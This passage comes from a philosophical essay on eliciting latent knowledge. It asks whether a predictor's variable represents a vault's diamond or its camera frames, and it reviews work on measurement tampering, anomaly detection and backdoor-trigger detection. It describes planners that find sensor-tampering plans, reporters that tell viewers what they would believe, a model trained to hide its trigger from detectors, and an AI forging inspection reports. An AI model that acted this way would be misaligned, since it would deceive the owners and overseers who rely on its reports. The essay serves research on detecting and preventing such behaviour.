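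Comparing networks with different training histories gives better evidence about function than editing a trained network. For example, predictors trained without the box clips failed to keep the ball, which gives us some reason to think that the trained predictor's response to boxes exists because it improved predictions of what opened boxes show. But this doesn't settle whether the response's function is to track balls or to anticipate pictures of them, and neither does Coelho Mollo and Millière's distinction between proximate and ultimate functions.

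More experiments of the same kind won't help if future observations fully determine the hidden state. Let H be the hidden state and O the complete series of later observations, and suppose some rule *h* gives H = *h*(O) in every case. Then whenever V matches H, it also matches *h*(O). A probe for H is therefore also a probe for *h*(O), and an edit that changes V from "H is true" to "H is false" also changes it from "*h*(O) is true" to "*h*(O) is false". The vault's second frame was a simple case, since it always revealed whether the diamond was there.

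Belief states have a similar problem, because each one fixes a probability for every possible series of later symbols. If two belief states give the same probabilities, learning to predict symbols doesn't train a network to distinguish them. If the probabilities differ, we can describe what the network distinguishes either as two beliefs about a hidden state or as two sets of expectations about symbols. Shai and colleagues ruled out that the network represents only the next symbol, but not that it represents expectations about all later symbols.

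The hidden states in such descriptions may not be the ones that produced the data. Riechers and colleagues trained networks on sequences that a single quantum bit could generate but that an ordinary hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to generate. The networks' activations matched the compact quantum description, although the networks were ordinary software. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that any two parallel series of symbols can be described as the behaviour of two agents responding to each other, whether or not any agents were involved. So if a network's activations match the states of some model of its data, this shows that the model is a good summary for prediction, but researchers need further evidence that its states correspond to things in the world.

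A diamond is a better test case than these states because we can check on it without the camera. We can therefore construct cases in which the whole recorded future doesn't match the room, for example by altering the camera and never restoring it, and then see whether V matches the room or the recording.

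## Sensor tampering as a test of what the variable means

When a screen shows a diamond that has been stolen, a high V is true if V is about the frame and false if V is about the diamond. In each of these five cases, the diamond is gone, but the recorded frame shows one and V is high. The cases differ in how the mismatch arises and whether any later observation could reveal it.

| What has happened | If V means "the frame will show a diamond" | If V means "the diamond is there" | Later observation that could expose an error |
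| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A screen shows the diamond and later comes down | true | false | A frame of the bare pedestal |
| A screen shows the diamond and never comes down | true | false | None from this camera |
| A thief feeds false images into the camera's cable, which never happened in training | true | false | A genuine frame, if someone repairs the cable |
| A glass copy stands on the pedestal | true | false | A hardness test, but perhaps no image |
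| The camera has sent false images since the first day of training | true | false, if V can be about the diamond at all | A genuine frame, if someone reconnects the camera |

A low V is better evidence of which reading is right than a high V, which can't settle the question. In the 10,000-episode example, the diamond variable was low behind the screen although the decoder drew a diamond. But this evidence is available only when the network can predict the tampering. If a theft is completely unpredictable, V will be high on either reading.

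The frame theorist can still say that V represents a conditional: with a clear view, the camera would record what looks like a diamond. In both screen cases, this conditional and "the diamond is there" are both false. For the glass copy, only the conditional is true. But training would be unlikely to make V go low for the copy unless glass sometimes led to different frames, for instance by cracking when the pedestal tipped over.

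The tampered cable is a problem for the view that V is about the diamond, because on that view V is false, yet the decoder still does what training shaped it to do. A defender of the view can compare this to a hen that calls her chicks when she has found no food. As the chicks arrive, a passer-by happens to drop some crumbs. The chicks eat, but the call was still false, because they didn't get their meal in the way that explains why chicks answer calls. Likewise, the decoder's picture matches the frame, but not in the way that explains why the decoder relies on V. This defence gets weaker if such tampering becomes common in training, because the matches it produces then help explain why V and the decoder are as they are.

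If the camera has sent false images since the first day, no diamond has ever contributed to a successful prediction. Millikan's theory then gives no reason to say that V is about the diamond, and even a real diamond in the vault wouldn't make V true. If the program that generates the images keeps a record of an imaginary diamond, V might be about that record. Reconnecting the camera and continuing the training could eventually give V a new function, though the theory doesn't specify how many genuine frames this would take.

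### A screen that never comes down

Suppose that the network has registered a permanent screen and the picture on it. Write *h* for everything else in its input, S for the screen and its picture, X for whether the diamond is still behind the screen, and F₁ to Fₙ for all the frames still to come. Then

P(F₁, …, Fₙ | *h*, S, X) = P(F₁, …, Fₙ | *h*, S)

so a network that has lost track of the diamond can predict every remaining frame as well as one that has kept track of it. In these episodes the loss gives training no reason to preserve the information.

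With temporary screens, the reason to keep track fades gradually as removal becomes less likely. Suppose the network predicts 20 frames after the screen goes up, and before each frame there is a chance *r* that the screen comes down for good. The expected number of frames that depend on the diamond is

Σ [1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ], for *k* from 1 to 20

which is about 12 frames if *r* is one in ten, 2 if it is one in a hundred and 0.2 if it is one in a thousand. It reaches zero only when the screen is certain to stay.

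If the network can't distinguish permanent screens from temporary ones, it has the same reason to track the diamond behind both. If it can distinguish them, for example because the permanent ones are bolted to the floor, the value of V depends on how the network computes it. An early layer might set V low as soon as it detects the theft, whatever kind of screen goes up afterwards. A network that learned to do this with temporary screens would probably do the same with a bolted one, since treating it differently would take extra computation that wouldn't reduce the loss.

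The loss doesn't penalise an exception either. If bolted screens are common in training, the network might do better to stop storing the diamond's location and use that capacity to predict how the screen flickers. More experience of permanent tampering therefore won't necessarily make V a better guide when tampering is permanent. To test this, one could adapt Xie and Alanwar's experiment with a ball in a box by training a predictor with red boxes that always open and blue ones that never do, then checking whether it keeps track of balls in the blue boxes.

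If V carries over, a low V behind a bolted screen can mean "no diamond" on Millikan's theory, even though V doesn't help the decoder there. This is because the temporary screens would explain why V exists and why the decoder uses it. A network trained only with bolted screens would have no such history, so its successes would give no reason to interpret its variable as "the diamond is there" rather than "the frames will show a diamond".

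### Does the predictor "know" about the tampering?

Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor must in some sense "know" that someone has tampered with the camera, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show once the camera stopped showing the room. Their example is a predictor that makes predictions with a Bayes net, a diagram of events in which arrows show what depends on what. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must affect the probabilities it assigns to the events in the diagram.

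For a trained network, the argument supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose one plan keeps the vault locked, so the next frame shows a diamond. A second plan lets a thief take the diamond, so the frame shows a bare pedestal. A third also lets the thief take it but swings a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, so the frame shows a diamond again. To predict different frames for the second and third plans, the network has to respond to something about the picture. It must therefore encode the cause of the frame somewhere, if only as the command that swings the picture into place.

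The network may still have no later variable that distinguishes the third plan from the first. It could compute a single variable for "thief let in and no picture", and predict a bare pedestal when that variable is high. The variable would be low both when the diamond is safe and when a picture has replaced it. If the network must also predict a frame after the picture swings away, it has to distinguish the two plans. But it could do so with a variable that registers the position of the picture's arm, and the argument doesn't show that this variable means "no diamond".

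In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues list informal signs that a network knows some fact. One is that a feature of its computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that this correlation causes a lower loss. Another is that the network's output on the given input does better than it would have if the fact had been otherwise. The list resembles Millikan's theory, since it ties knowledge to what explains success, though they don't offer these signs as necessary conditions.

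These signs give different results for the screen and the diamond. With a permanent screen, the prediction would be exactly as accurate if the diamond were still there, so the second sign is missing for the fact that the diamond is gone. If the diamond were gone and there were no screen, the prediction of a diamond would be wrong, so the second sign is present for the fact that a screen is up. We would therefore have better grounds for saying that the predictor represents the screen than that it represents the theft. That might be enough for the owner, because she could reject every plan that blocks the camera.

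The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* later raised the possibility that a predictor could be accurate without distinguishing tampering from the normal case. Its analogy is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test *n*, you pick a smaller number *a*, multiply *n* copies of it together and divide by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. But some rare non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17), which passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561.

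A program that runs only this test correctly computes that 561 and the prime 563 both pass, but nothing it computes shows that only 563 is prime. Someone who used only this test to search for large primes with a rare extra property might find a Carmichael number instead. Similarly, a planner that searches for actions leading to a diamond on camera might find one that tampers with the camera, and nothing in the predictor would flag the tampering.

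There are better primality tests. One uses the fact that, for a prime *n*, the only numbers below *n* whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. For 561 there are others, such as 67, whose square is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1. The Fermat test doesn't contain this test, and mathematicians had to discover it separately. The Alignment Research Center knows of no clear case in which two different mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart. Even so, the post puts the chance at only about 20 per cent that some general principle of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out undetectable tampering.

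### Whether information would be enough

Demski defines meaning as what something has been optimized to reflect. He has suggested that eliciting latent knowledge may not need meaning in this sense, and he finds it plausible that we care about raw informational content there instead. The owner wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault, and a variable that reveals this is useful to her even if that isn't its function.

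She would need to measure how much information V adds to the predicted frame, though, since she can already see the frame. Suppose she collects 200 episodes in which the frame shows a diamond, and the diamond is real in half of them. A variable that tracks the diamond perfectly tells her whether each one is real, which is one bit per episode, while a variable that tracks the frame adds nothing because it is high in all 200. She can measure how much V adds without settling any dispute about function.

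Containing information about the diamond is also too weak a requirement. The network computes its activations from its input, so the input contains at least as much information about the diamond as they do, and the owner already has the input. She can't use it because the planned actions are too complicated for her to work out what they will do, just as the number 561 contains all the information about its factors without making them obvious. She needs the information in a form she can extract, which brings back the Alignment Research Center's worry about whether an efficient method exists.

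The owner can also measure how much information V gives her only in episodes where she knows the truth. A second output trained on those episodes might learn to match what a human viewer would believe. V's history could help her, since a variable shaped by temporary screens is more likely to be accurate when a new screen blocks the view than a variable shaped by single frames. But knowing V's function wouldn't guarantee that V is accurate. Like a beaver's tail slap, V could have the right meaning and still usually be wrong. For the owner's purposes, Demski's suggestion seems right if "information" means information she can extract and has some reason to trust in new cases.

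### Looking for an unusual reason

An owner might also detect tampering without finding any variable that means "diamond". The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), proposes starting with episodes in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. Researchers would look for an explanation, in terms of the network's weights and inputs, of why it predicts a diamond in those episodes. They would then check whether the same explanation applies to each new plan.

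Suppose the network predicts a steady image of a diamond because it models light reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays steady, but only because the robber chose a fake that looks the same. The Alignment Research Center argues that the explanation would fail even for a replica with every atom in the right place. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances don't alter it, but the swap is an enormous disturbance that the robber engineered to leave no trace.

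Such a detector would look for an ordinary prediction with an unusual source. Suppose a network has one variable for the diamond and one for the screen, each either 0 or 1, and predicts a diamond when they add up to 1. In the trusted episodes the screen is never up and the diamond is there 90 per cent of the time, so the average prediction is 0.9. In a new episode the diamond is gone, the screen is up and the prediction is 1, which is 0.1 above average. The diamond variable contributes −0.9 to this difference and the screen variable contributes +1.

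If the network had only a variable that tracked the frame, that variable would account for the whole 0.1 and nothing would look odd. The detector would then have to examine how earlier layers produced the variable, which in Millikan's terms means examining the producer as well as the consumer.

The "normal reason" in this proposal resembles Millikan's Normal explanation, since both are based on past cases and may not cover a new one. But Millikan's explanation depends on how the mechanism came to exist, whereas the Alignment Research Center wants to explain the network's behaviour from its weights alone, on the grounds that the training process adds nothing to the explanation once the weights are known. Two identical networks with different pasts would therefore get the same explanation, as long as researchers used the same trusted episodes. If the camera had sent false images from the start,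 there would be no trusted episodes, and a detector built on those recordings might flag the first real diamond as an anomaly.

### Tests on tampered measurements and planted triggers

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents an early set of tests for this problem. It contains four text datasets, one of them modelled on the vault. Each example in that dataset is a short Python program that puts a diamond object in a vault, lets a "protector" and a "robber" run some code, and then makes three measurements: the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. A robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the shine and the description.

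Roger and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the measurements. They then tried to distinguish programs that kept the diamond from those that only passed all three measurements, without using the true answers for any program in which tampering was possible. They had 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10 per cent of which passed all three measurements without a diamond.

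No later measurement exposes those fakes, so for the model they are like permanent screens. But another 15 per cent of the untrusted programs pass some measurements and fail others. Each measurement comes out positive if the diamond is there or if someone has tampered with that measurement, so representing the diamond's absence helps the model predict the mixed results. Training on these partial failures therefore favours tracking the diamond, and this tracking might carry over to the successful fakes. One of the techniques trained a probe to recognise mixed results and then applied it to programs that passed every measurement.

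On the vault dataset, four techniques beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues say in one place that these techniques came close to a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that they did not. They also describe the vault dataset as the least realistic of their four datasets. On a dataset of stories in which an AI may deceive an auditor about its profits, the probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect and none of the techniques came near it, so the information could be learned but was hard to pick out without labels.

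In a post about this work, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers call tampering their best guess at the most important and tractable class of ELK problems. A commenter objects that for most important tasks, nobody can build the robust, redundant measurements the approach requires.

Work on anomaly detection has mostly used artificial substitutes for tampering. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models that answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. A detector learned the typical pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions, then scored harder questions by how far their probe outputs departed from that pattern.

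Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were responding only to the names. When they replaced Alice and Bob with two groups of 16 names and tested the detectors on names they hadn't seen, detection usually became harder. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one detector that could also use unlabelled test questions averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on another. No detector worked on every model and task. An EleutherAI post, *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, reports that methods based on how parts of the network affect its output did not consistently beat methods that use only activations. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), progress depends on better ways of dividing a network into mechanisms, because current tools show which features are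 active but not which mechanisms are.

A newer method uses losses instead of activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to a network's weights and record how the loss on a new input varies with the losses on trusted inputs. If an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, changes that impair its wing detection should affect the losses on a new aeroplane image and on the trusted ones alike. If it labels the new image "aeroplane" because an attacker trained it to respond to a checkerboard pattern, the losses should vary more independently.

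The method scored at least 0.98 on every language model with a planted trigger. One of these models had been trained to hide its trigger from detectors that read activations. The method scored 1.00 on that model, and the best older method scored 0.91. Keenan and colleagues also tested the method on unfamiliar images and on images altered to fool a classifier, but not on tampered sensors. The method requires a set of examples for which people trust the network's mechanism as well as its answer, and they acknowledge that such a set may be hard to obtain.

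The idea has become less central at the Alignment Research Center. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the centre's plans, lists anomaly detection as optional and mostly set aside for now, because nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano, who has returned to lead the centre, writes in *Returning to ARC* that explaining why an observed regularity holds should still help researchers define a loss in terms of that regularity's cause. He expects the main bottleneck to be finding such explanations at all.

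## Training signals that could tie a variable to the diamond

Engineers who can't find a variable about the diamond in a finished predictor could try to create one by changing the training objective. They might install more cameras, ask people about the video or send someone to open the vault, and then train the network to predict the results as well as the frames. Adding such a signal won't necessarily help.

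Let S be the signal, D whether the diamond is there, and F everything the original camera records in an episode. Training on S can favour tracking D over tracking F only if

I(S; D | F) > 0

The left side is the information that S gives about the diamond, on average, to someone who already knows the frames. If it is zero, F screens off D from S, so that

P(S | F, D) = P(S | F)

and a network that knew about both the frames and the diamond could predict S no better than one that knew only about the frames. The network might still track the diamond for another reason, such as economy when it has many frames to predict, but not because of S.

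Whether a signal meets the condition depends on what F includes. If F is only the earlier frame, a frame recorded after a screen has come down meets the condition, which is why it favoured a variable for the diamond. Once F includes both frames, the later one adds nothing, so the frame theorist could say that the variable was about the two frames together.

If an inspector opens the vault in a random tenth of the 10,000 one-frame episodes, the network must predict what she finds as well as what the camera shows. She visits about 890 vaults with a real diamond, 100 with a bare pedestal in plain view, and 10 in which a screen hides the theft, out of 100 such episodes in total. Those last 10 visits are the only ones in which her finding differs from what the frame shows. Her findings provide about 0.008 bits of information per episode, on average, about the diamond beyond what the frame gives,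 compared with 0.079 bits if she opened the vault every time.

Ten visits may be too few to tie a variable to the diamond if the network has room for only one variable. A variable that tracks the diamond causes 100 errors, all about frames, while one that tracks the frame causes 10, all about inspections. Training would favour the diamond only if each inspection error counted more than ten times as much as a frame error. A network that can store the diamond and the screen separately avoids both kinds of error. Before the inspections, it did no better than a network that tracked only the frame, but with even 10 visits it would make fewer errors, so training would tend to favour it.

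The inspector's choice of episodes matters too. If she went in only when the video showed a bare pedestal, even 1,000 visits would add no information, because the frame would already be enough to tell whether the diamond was there.

### Cameras and viewers

A new camera meets the condition if it sometimes has a clear view when a screen blocks the original camera. Suppose it shows the bare pedestal in 90 of the 100 tampered episodes. To predict both cameras' pictures, the network has to distinguish those 90 episodes from ones with a real diamond. But the new pictures are camera frames too, so a frame theorist can add them to F. Also, in the other 10 episodes, both cameras show a diamond that isn't there.

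Christiano and colleagues mention having many cameras watch one another, so that it is hard to tamper with all of them at once. This should work better against accidents than against a planner that searches through many plans. If one plan in ten fools any given camera, independently of the others, then one plan in a million fools all six cameras in a vault. A planner that compares ten million plans will find about ten that do, and if it rates plans by their predicted frames, it has no basis for rejecting them.

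Training on people's answers about the video might seem better, because the engineers can ask directly about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, that uses the same inner variables as the decoder but answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers would train the reporter on episodes that people find easy to judge and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

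Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The translator would find the diamond's position and choose the matching description. A human simulator uses only the planned actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

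If viewers judge all 10,000 episodes by the picture, they answer "yes" in the 100 with a convincing screen. Training then marks the translator wrong 100 times and the simulator never. Without those episodes, the two reporters score equally well, so training still doesn't favor the translator. The viewers' answers don't meet the condition, because the diamond affects them only through the video.

Viewers who also see the planned actions might recognise a command that moves a picture in front of the lens. Their answers would then depend on whether the diamond is there, even when the frames are the same, but a simulator could infer the same thing from the same commands.

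Christiano and colleagues also consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them, while a viewer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. The operator's answer depends on the diamond in a way that the viewer's doesn't, so it meets the condition, and training on it penalises a reporter that imitates the viewer.

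It doesn't penalise a simulator that reasons more thoroughly than the viewer. Such a reporter could check all one hundred weaknesses, match every answer the operator gives, and still be fooled by a weakness no person would think of. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. It rules out the frame as what training favours, but leaves other candidates, such as what a very careful person would conclude.

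*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists other obstacles, including that a model may be able to predict someone's mistaken belief before it has worked out the truth. ARC suspects that better data can't solve the problem and that the loss needs a term that depends on the model's structure. For example, if the translator and the simulator fit the data equally well, a penalty on complexity might favor the translator, provided it was simpler. On Millikan's theory, however, this may not make the reporter's answers about the diamond, because simplicity would explain only why training kept the translator instead of the simulator. Matching people's answers would still explain why training kept either.

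### Opening the vault

Unlike a viewer, an inspector can scratch the diamond to find out whether it is glass, and she doesn't depend on the camera. That matters in one of ARC's hardest cases, in which tampering disconnects the camera and the vault's machinery from the real room and replaces them with a convincing simulation. Later commands sent through that machinery wouldn't reveal anything wrong, but someone who walked in would see the empty pedestal.

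Her findings still have to reach the training program. Christiano and colleagues treat an on-site inspector as one more kind of sensor, and worry that the vault's AI might incapacitate her and write the report itself. Suppose thieves forge the report in three of the 10 tampered episodes she visits. A variable that tracks the diamond then causes three errors in predicting reports, while one that tracks the report causes none, which is the same problem as with the screens on a smaller scale.

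Inspections can also give V another consumer. A reporter that learns to predict the inspection reports develops along with V, and it succeeds when its answer matches the report. If V is about the diamond, we can explain both kinds of success. The frames and the reports both matched because V corresponded to the diamond and a second variable corresponded to the screen. The rival explanation is still available, but it has to include both frames and reports, so it is less simple than it was with one frame.

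### Rewards for true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière think human feedback can give a language model functions that concern the world, beyond its proximate function of predicting tokens. Developers choose prompts, including factual questions with only one true answer, and have the model respond to each several times. Workers rank the responses by norms such as truthfulness. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model acquires the function of producing true statements. A false answer is then a failure and a misrepresentation, even if the model often gives false answers.

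They seem to be right when the raters know something that the training text doesn't contain. If that text often says persimmons cure mumps, learning to predict it favours an answer that repeats the claim. A rater who has seen clinical trial results will rank that answer low, and her ranking depends on what persimmons do as well as on what people write about them. If she only checked the web pages that the model learned from, her ranking would add no information.

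The procedure is less suitable for learning about one particular diamond. During reinforcement learning, the score is a fixed function of the prompt and the answer:

score = r(prompt, answer)

If two vaults produce identical videos and the model answers "the diamond is safe" for both, the answers get the same score, even if one vault is empty. The reward model can retain a stable fact about persimmons from earlier rankings, but it has no access to what happened in a vault after the rankings ended. To tie the score to the diamond, someone would have to open the vault that the answer is about and use what they find to set the reward.

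Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a direct link between representations and things in the world is what matters here, but holds that how language models could have one is still an unsolved problem. A critic might worry, for instance, that a model trained on rankings is linked to the world only through its human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly answer this worry by arguing that a state can be about something even if its connection to that thing depends on other people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and learned about it from others, who may have learned about it the same way, yet their thoughts are about uranium. But this answer requires that someone in the chain has been in contact with the thing, and a rater who only watches the video hasn't been in contact with the diamond.

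Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its prompt without changing its weights. A prompt might pair several colour words with numerical colour codes and then ask for the code of a new word. They argue that the examples set a standard that concerns actual colours. They cite findings that in-context learning works like a kind of gradient descent inside the network, though its results disappear when the prompt ends.

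For the vault, the prompt could contain 20 past episodes, each with a frame and the inspector's finding. If one episode in a hundred involves a screen, there is only about an 18 per cent chance that any of the 20 does. If none does, "report whether there is a diamond" and "report whether the frame shows one" fit the examples equally well. Engineers could make the task clear by deliberately including an episode with a screen.

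On Millikan's theory, a clear task doesn't by itself give a state a function. A state formed for this prompt could get a function only from a general mechanism that training favoured, as with the beliefs that language models form about newly designed processes. That mechanism could give the new state the function of continuing the prompt's pattern. Whether it could also give the state the function of tracking a diamond depends on what made earlier continuations successful, which is what the dispute about prediction is about.

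### Rewards for what happens

Some systems earn rewards by acting. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a simulated three-dimensional room. The agent first explores, looking at each unfamiliar object and receiving its name, such as "This is a dax". The program then rearranges everything and gives an instruction such as "pick up a dax". The reward depends on whether the agent carries out the instruction. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's states are about the objects in its simulated world.

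This reward depends on what the agent picks up, so it is a better starting point than a reward for matching pictures, but it may still fail the condition. If objects that look alike to the agent always bring the same reward, the images determine the right response, and the training gives no reason to say that the agent represents the object rather than its appearance. To separate the two, the designers would need a case such as a picture of a dax on the wall, which looks like a dax from a distance but brings no reward when the agent reaches for it.

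In the robot system SayCan, a language model divides a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps like finding the apple and picking it up, and a separate controller moves the robot. The robot needs a real apple to succeed, but its success or failure never changes the language model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore deny that having a body gives this language model any new connection to the world. They add that the examples in its prompt set goals to be achieved rather than describe how the world is.

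In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images, language, the positions of the robot's own joints and recorded movements. They think at least some of these models' inner states persist because those states help the robot bring about certain results. Joint positions could also help with the diamond. A robotic hand that closes on a real diamond stops at a certain width, while one that closes on a picture keeps going, so the joint readings can differ even when the camera images look the same.

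Developers also use rewards that a program computes without human judgment, for instance by checking a mathematical answer or running code on a set of tests. When the task is to write a formal proof, the check is close to the fact that matters, because the proof's validity depends only on what the checker reads. Tests of code are less reliable, because a program can return the expected outputs for the tested inputs and fail on every other input.

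Some substitutes could pass an automatic check of the diamond, just as faulty code can pass its tests. A scale under the pedestal can't distinguish a diamond from glass of the same weight, and a hardness test would exclude the glass but not some harder substitutes. Similarly, a reward based only on the Fermat test would be the same for 561, which isn't prime, and 563, which is. A better check would exclude more substitutes, but training would still reward any that passed as much as the diamond.

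Engineers could avoid the limits of sensors by training the predictor in a simulated vault, where the program stores whether the diamond is there. The reward could then use the stored value in all 10,000 episodes, including all 100 with a screen. This signal meets the condition more easily than any other considered so far. But the reward depends on a value in the computer's memory, so if a bug let a simulated thief carry off the diamond without changing the value, training would favour a variable that stayed high. If the engineers then moved the network to a real vault and froze its weights, no real diamond would have contributed to any of the successes that explain V. Further training with a real diamond could change that.

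A company could also select whole systems by what happens to their diamonds. Suppose it runs 1,000 vaults, each with a planner that ranks plans by V. After each round, it opens all the vaults, deletes the systems that lost their diamonds and replaces them with copies of those that didn't. At the start, V tracks the diamond in half of the systems and the frame in the other half. Each round, 1 per cent of the diamond-tracking systems and 5 per cent of the frame-tracking systems lose their diamonds. The ratio of diamond-tracking to frame-tracking systems therefore grows by a factor of about 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, per round. It takes 54 rounds for the diamond-tracking systems to make up nine-tenths of the total.

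That is much slower than gradient descent, which can correct millions of weights after every batch of frames. But it gives V a new consumer, the planner, whose past uses of V helped to preserve the system when they kept a diamond safe. The decoder may still use V to draw frames, so V could serve two consumers with different needs. At least for the planner, "the diamond will be there" is as natural a content for V as "food there" is for the frog's signal.

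### The regress objection

A critic can reply that none of these signals brings the diamond itself into training. Each arrives through some channel, and training responds only to what comes out at the end:

| Signal | What reaches training | How it could differ from the diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New camera | A recorded frame | A screen blocks this camera too |
| Viewer's answer | A typed answer | The picture fools the viewer |
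| Inspection | A written report | Someone forges the report |
| Automatic check | A sensor reading | A substitute passes the test |
| Simulator | A value in memory | A bug leaves the value unchanged |
| Survival of the diamond | A decision to copy or delete the weights | Someone bribes the auditor |

If C is what reaches training, then

P(weight change | C, D) = P(weight change | C)

when we also hold fixed the network's inputs and its current weights. The critic concludes that V's function is to match C. Adding another signal to check C won't help, because that signal will also have a channel. This is the fourth premise of the argument for frames, with reports or sensor readings in place of frames.

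However, evolution works through channels too. A fly helps a frog reproduce by putting nutrients into its blood. Once we know which nutrients reached the blood, learning that they came from a fly doesn't change how many offspring we should expect. If this were enough to exclude the fly, the frog's visual state would represent nutrients in its blood. The same argument would then exclude the nutrients in favour of their next effect, and so on until the state represented offspring. Anyone who accepts that the frog represents food has to reject this argument, and so can't use it against the diamond.

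That reply answers the critic's general argument, but some signals are still better than others. The frog uses the sign to strike, gets the food, absorbs nutrients and has offspring, so food is a step between using the sign and benefiting from it. Selecting systems by whether diamonds survive has the same structure. The planner uses V to choose a plan, the plan keeps the diamond safe, an auditor finds it there, and the company copies the weights. Successful uses of V preserve the diamond, and the auditor's decision comes later, as the nutrients do in the frog's case.

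Hill's agent also fits this pattern, since picking up the right object brings the reward. A network that predicts an inspector's report doesn't fit it. The reporter uses V to produce a predicted report, the diamond helps to produce the actual one, and the prediction succeeds when the two match. Nothing the reporter does with V affects the diamond. We can still say that the diamond explains why the reports matched, but the comparison with the frog gives no extra support for that claim.

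The two cases also differ in that reports are easier to fake than meals. A laboratory could drip nutrients into frogs whenever they struck at lead pellets, but nothing in a pond does this. On Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on how past successes came about, not on how they could have. If one surviving system in a hundred owed its survival to a bribed auditor, the diamond would still explain nearly all the successes. If half of them did, it would be hard to say why V was about diamonds and not about favourable audits. A planner that searches for plans that produce favourable audits could move a company from the first situation to the second.

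Animals face a version of this problem when they learn. Rats work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no food value, so the reward that shapes their learning is at least partly a taste. Over many generations, natural selection keeps the taste roughly in line with food, because animals that prefer useless things leave fewer descendants. Engineers could copy this arrangement if they trained the network on sensor readings every day and occasionally replaced any sensor whose readings failed to protect diamonds. The sensor would then have the function of tracking the diamond, and V would have the function of matching the sensor. Whether V would also acquire the sensor's function depends on whether functions can pass from one thing to another.

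### What the engineers intended

Millikan thinks they can. A chameleon's new skin pattern gets its function from the mechanism that produces it, and Millikan calls functions of this kind derived. She applies the idea to explicit intentions, which have the function of bringing about what the person intends. If an intention does this by producing a tool, the tool gets a function from the intention. A can opener of an entirely new design is therefore for opening cans, even if it has never opened one. Millikan's example of a new device is a train brake that Christopher Robin makes with string and calls very good, though "it hasn't worked yet".

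If the engineers build the predictor to protect a diamond, the whole system has the derived function of protecting it. This function comes from the engineers' intention, not from the loss, so the regress objection doesn't affect it. The intention concerns the diamond itself, not a report about it.

It is harder to show that V shares this function. The engineers did not design V and may not know it exists. They wanted a predictor that matched frames because they expected that to help protect the diamond. An unplanned part seems to get its function from how it contributes to the predictor, so V's function again depends on what explains the predictor's success. The case is stronger for an output that the engineers add and label "diamond present", because they intend it to track the diamond, much as the maker of a can opener intends it to open cans.

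But a function derived from the engineers' intention is compatible with almost any behaviour. Suppose the engineers train the labelled output on viewers' answers and get a human simulator, which answers "yes" when the vault is empty but a screen convincingly shows the diamond. That answer is a mistake by the engineers' intention, but it is exactly what past rewards favoured. Millikan's theory seems to allow both functions. She points out that producers sometimes work in abnormal conditions and give their products derived functions that the products can't perform. The engineers' intention would make the "yes" an error, but it wouldn't give the owner any reason to expect a correct answer next time.

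Engineers can make their intention more than a label by acting on it. If they keep outputs that pass inspections and discard those that fail, the intention affects which outputs survive, and the function derived from the intention matches the function from selection. In that case, though, the inspections mostly determine the function.

### What error correction moves towards

On all of these proposals, a variable's content depends on its past. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that it depends instead on how learning is likely to change the variable. On this theory, a representation's content is whatever property of the environment error correction is systematically likely to make the representation indicate better, if it revises the representation at all.

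In Buckner's example, someone mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. She expects quacking and feathers, notices that they are missing, and gives more weight to quacking in future. Her mistake is about ducks because such corrections will make her better at recognising ducks. Similarly, when a three-year-old at the zoo calls a tiger a big kitty, her representation is already about cats, since she will almost certainly learn to exclude tigers from it. A frog that never stops striking at pellets has no content of this kind, because nothing in it would correct the error.

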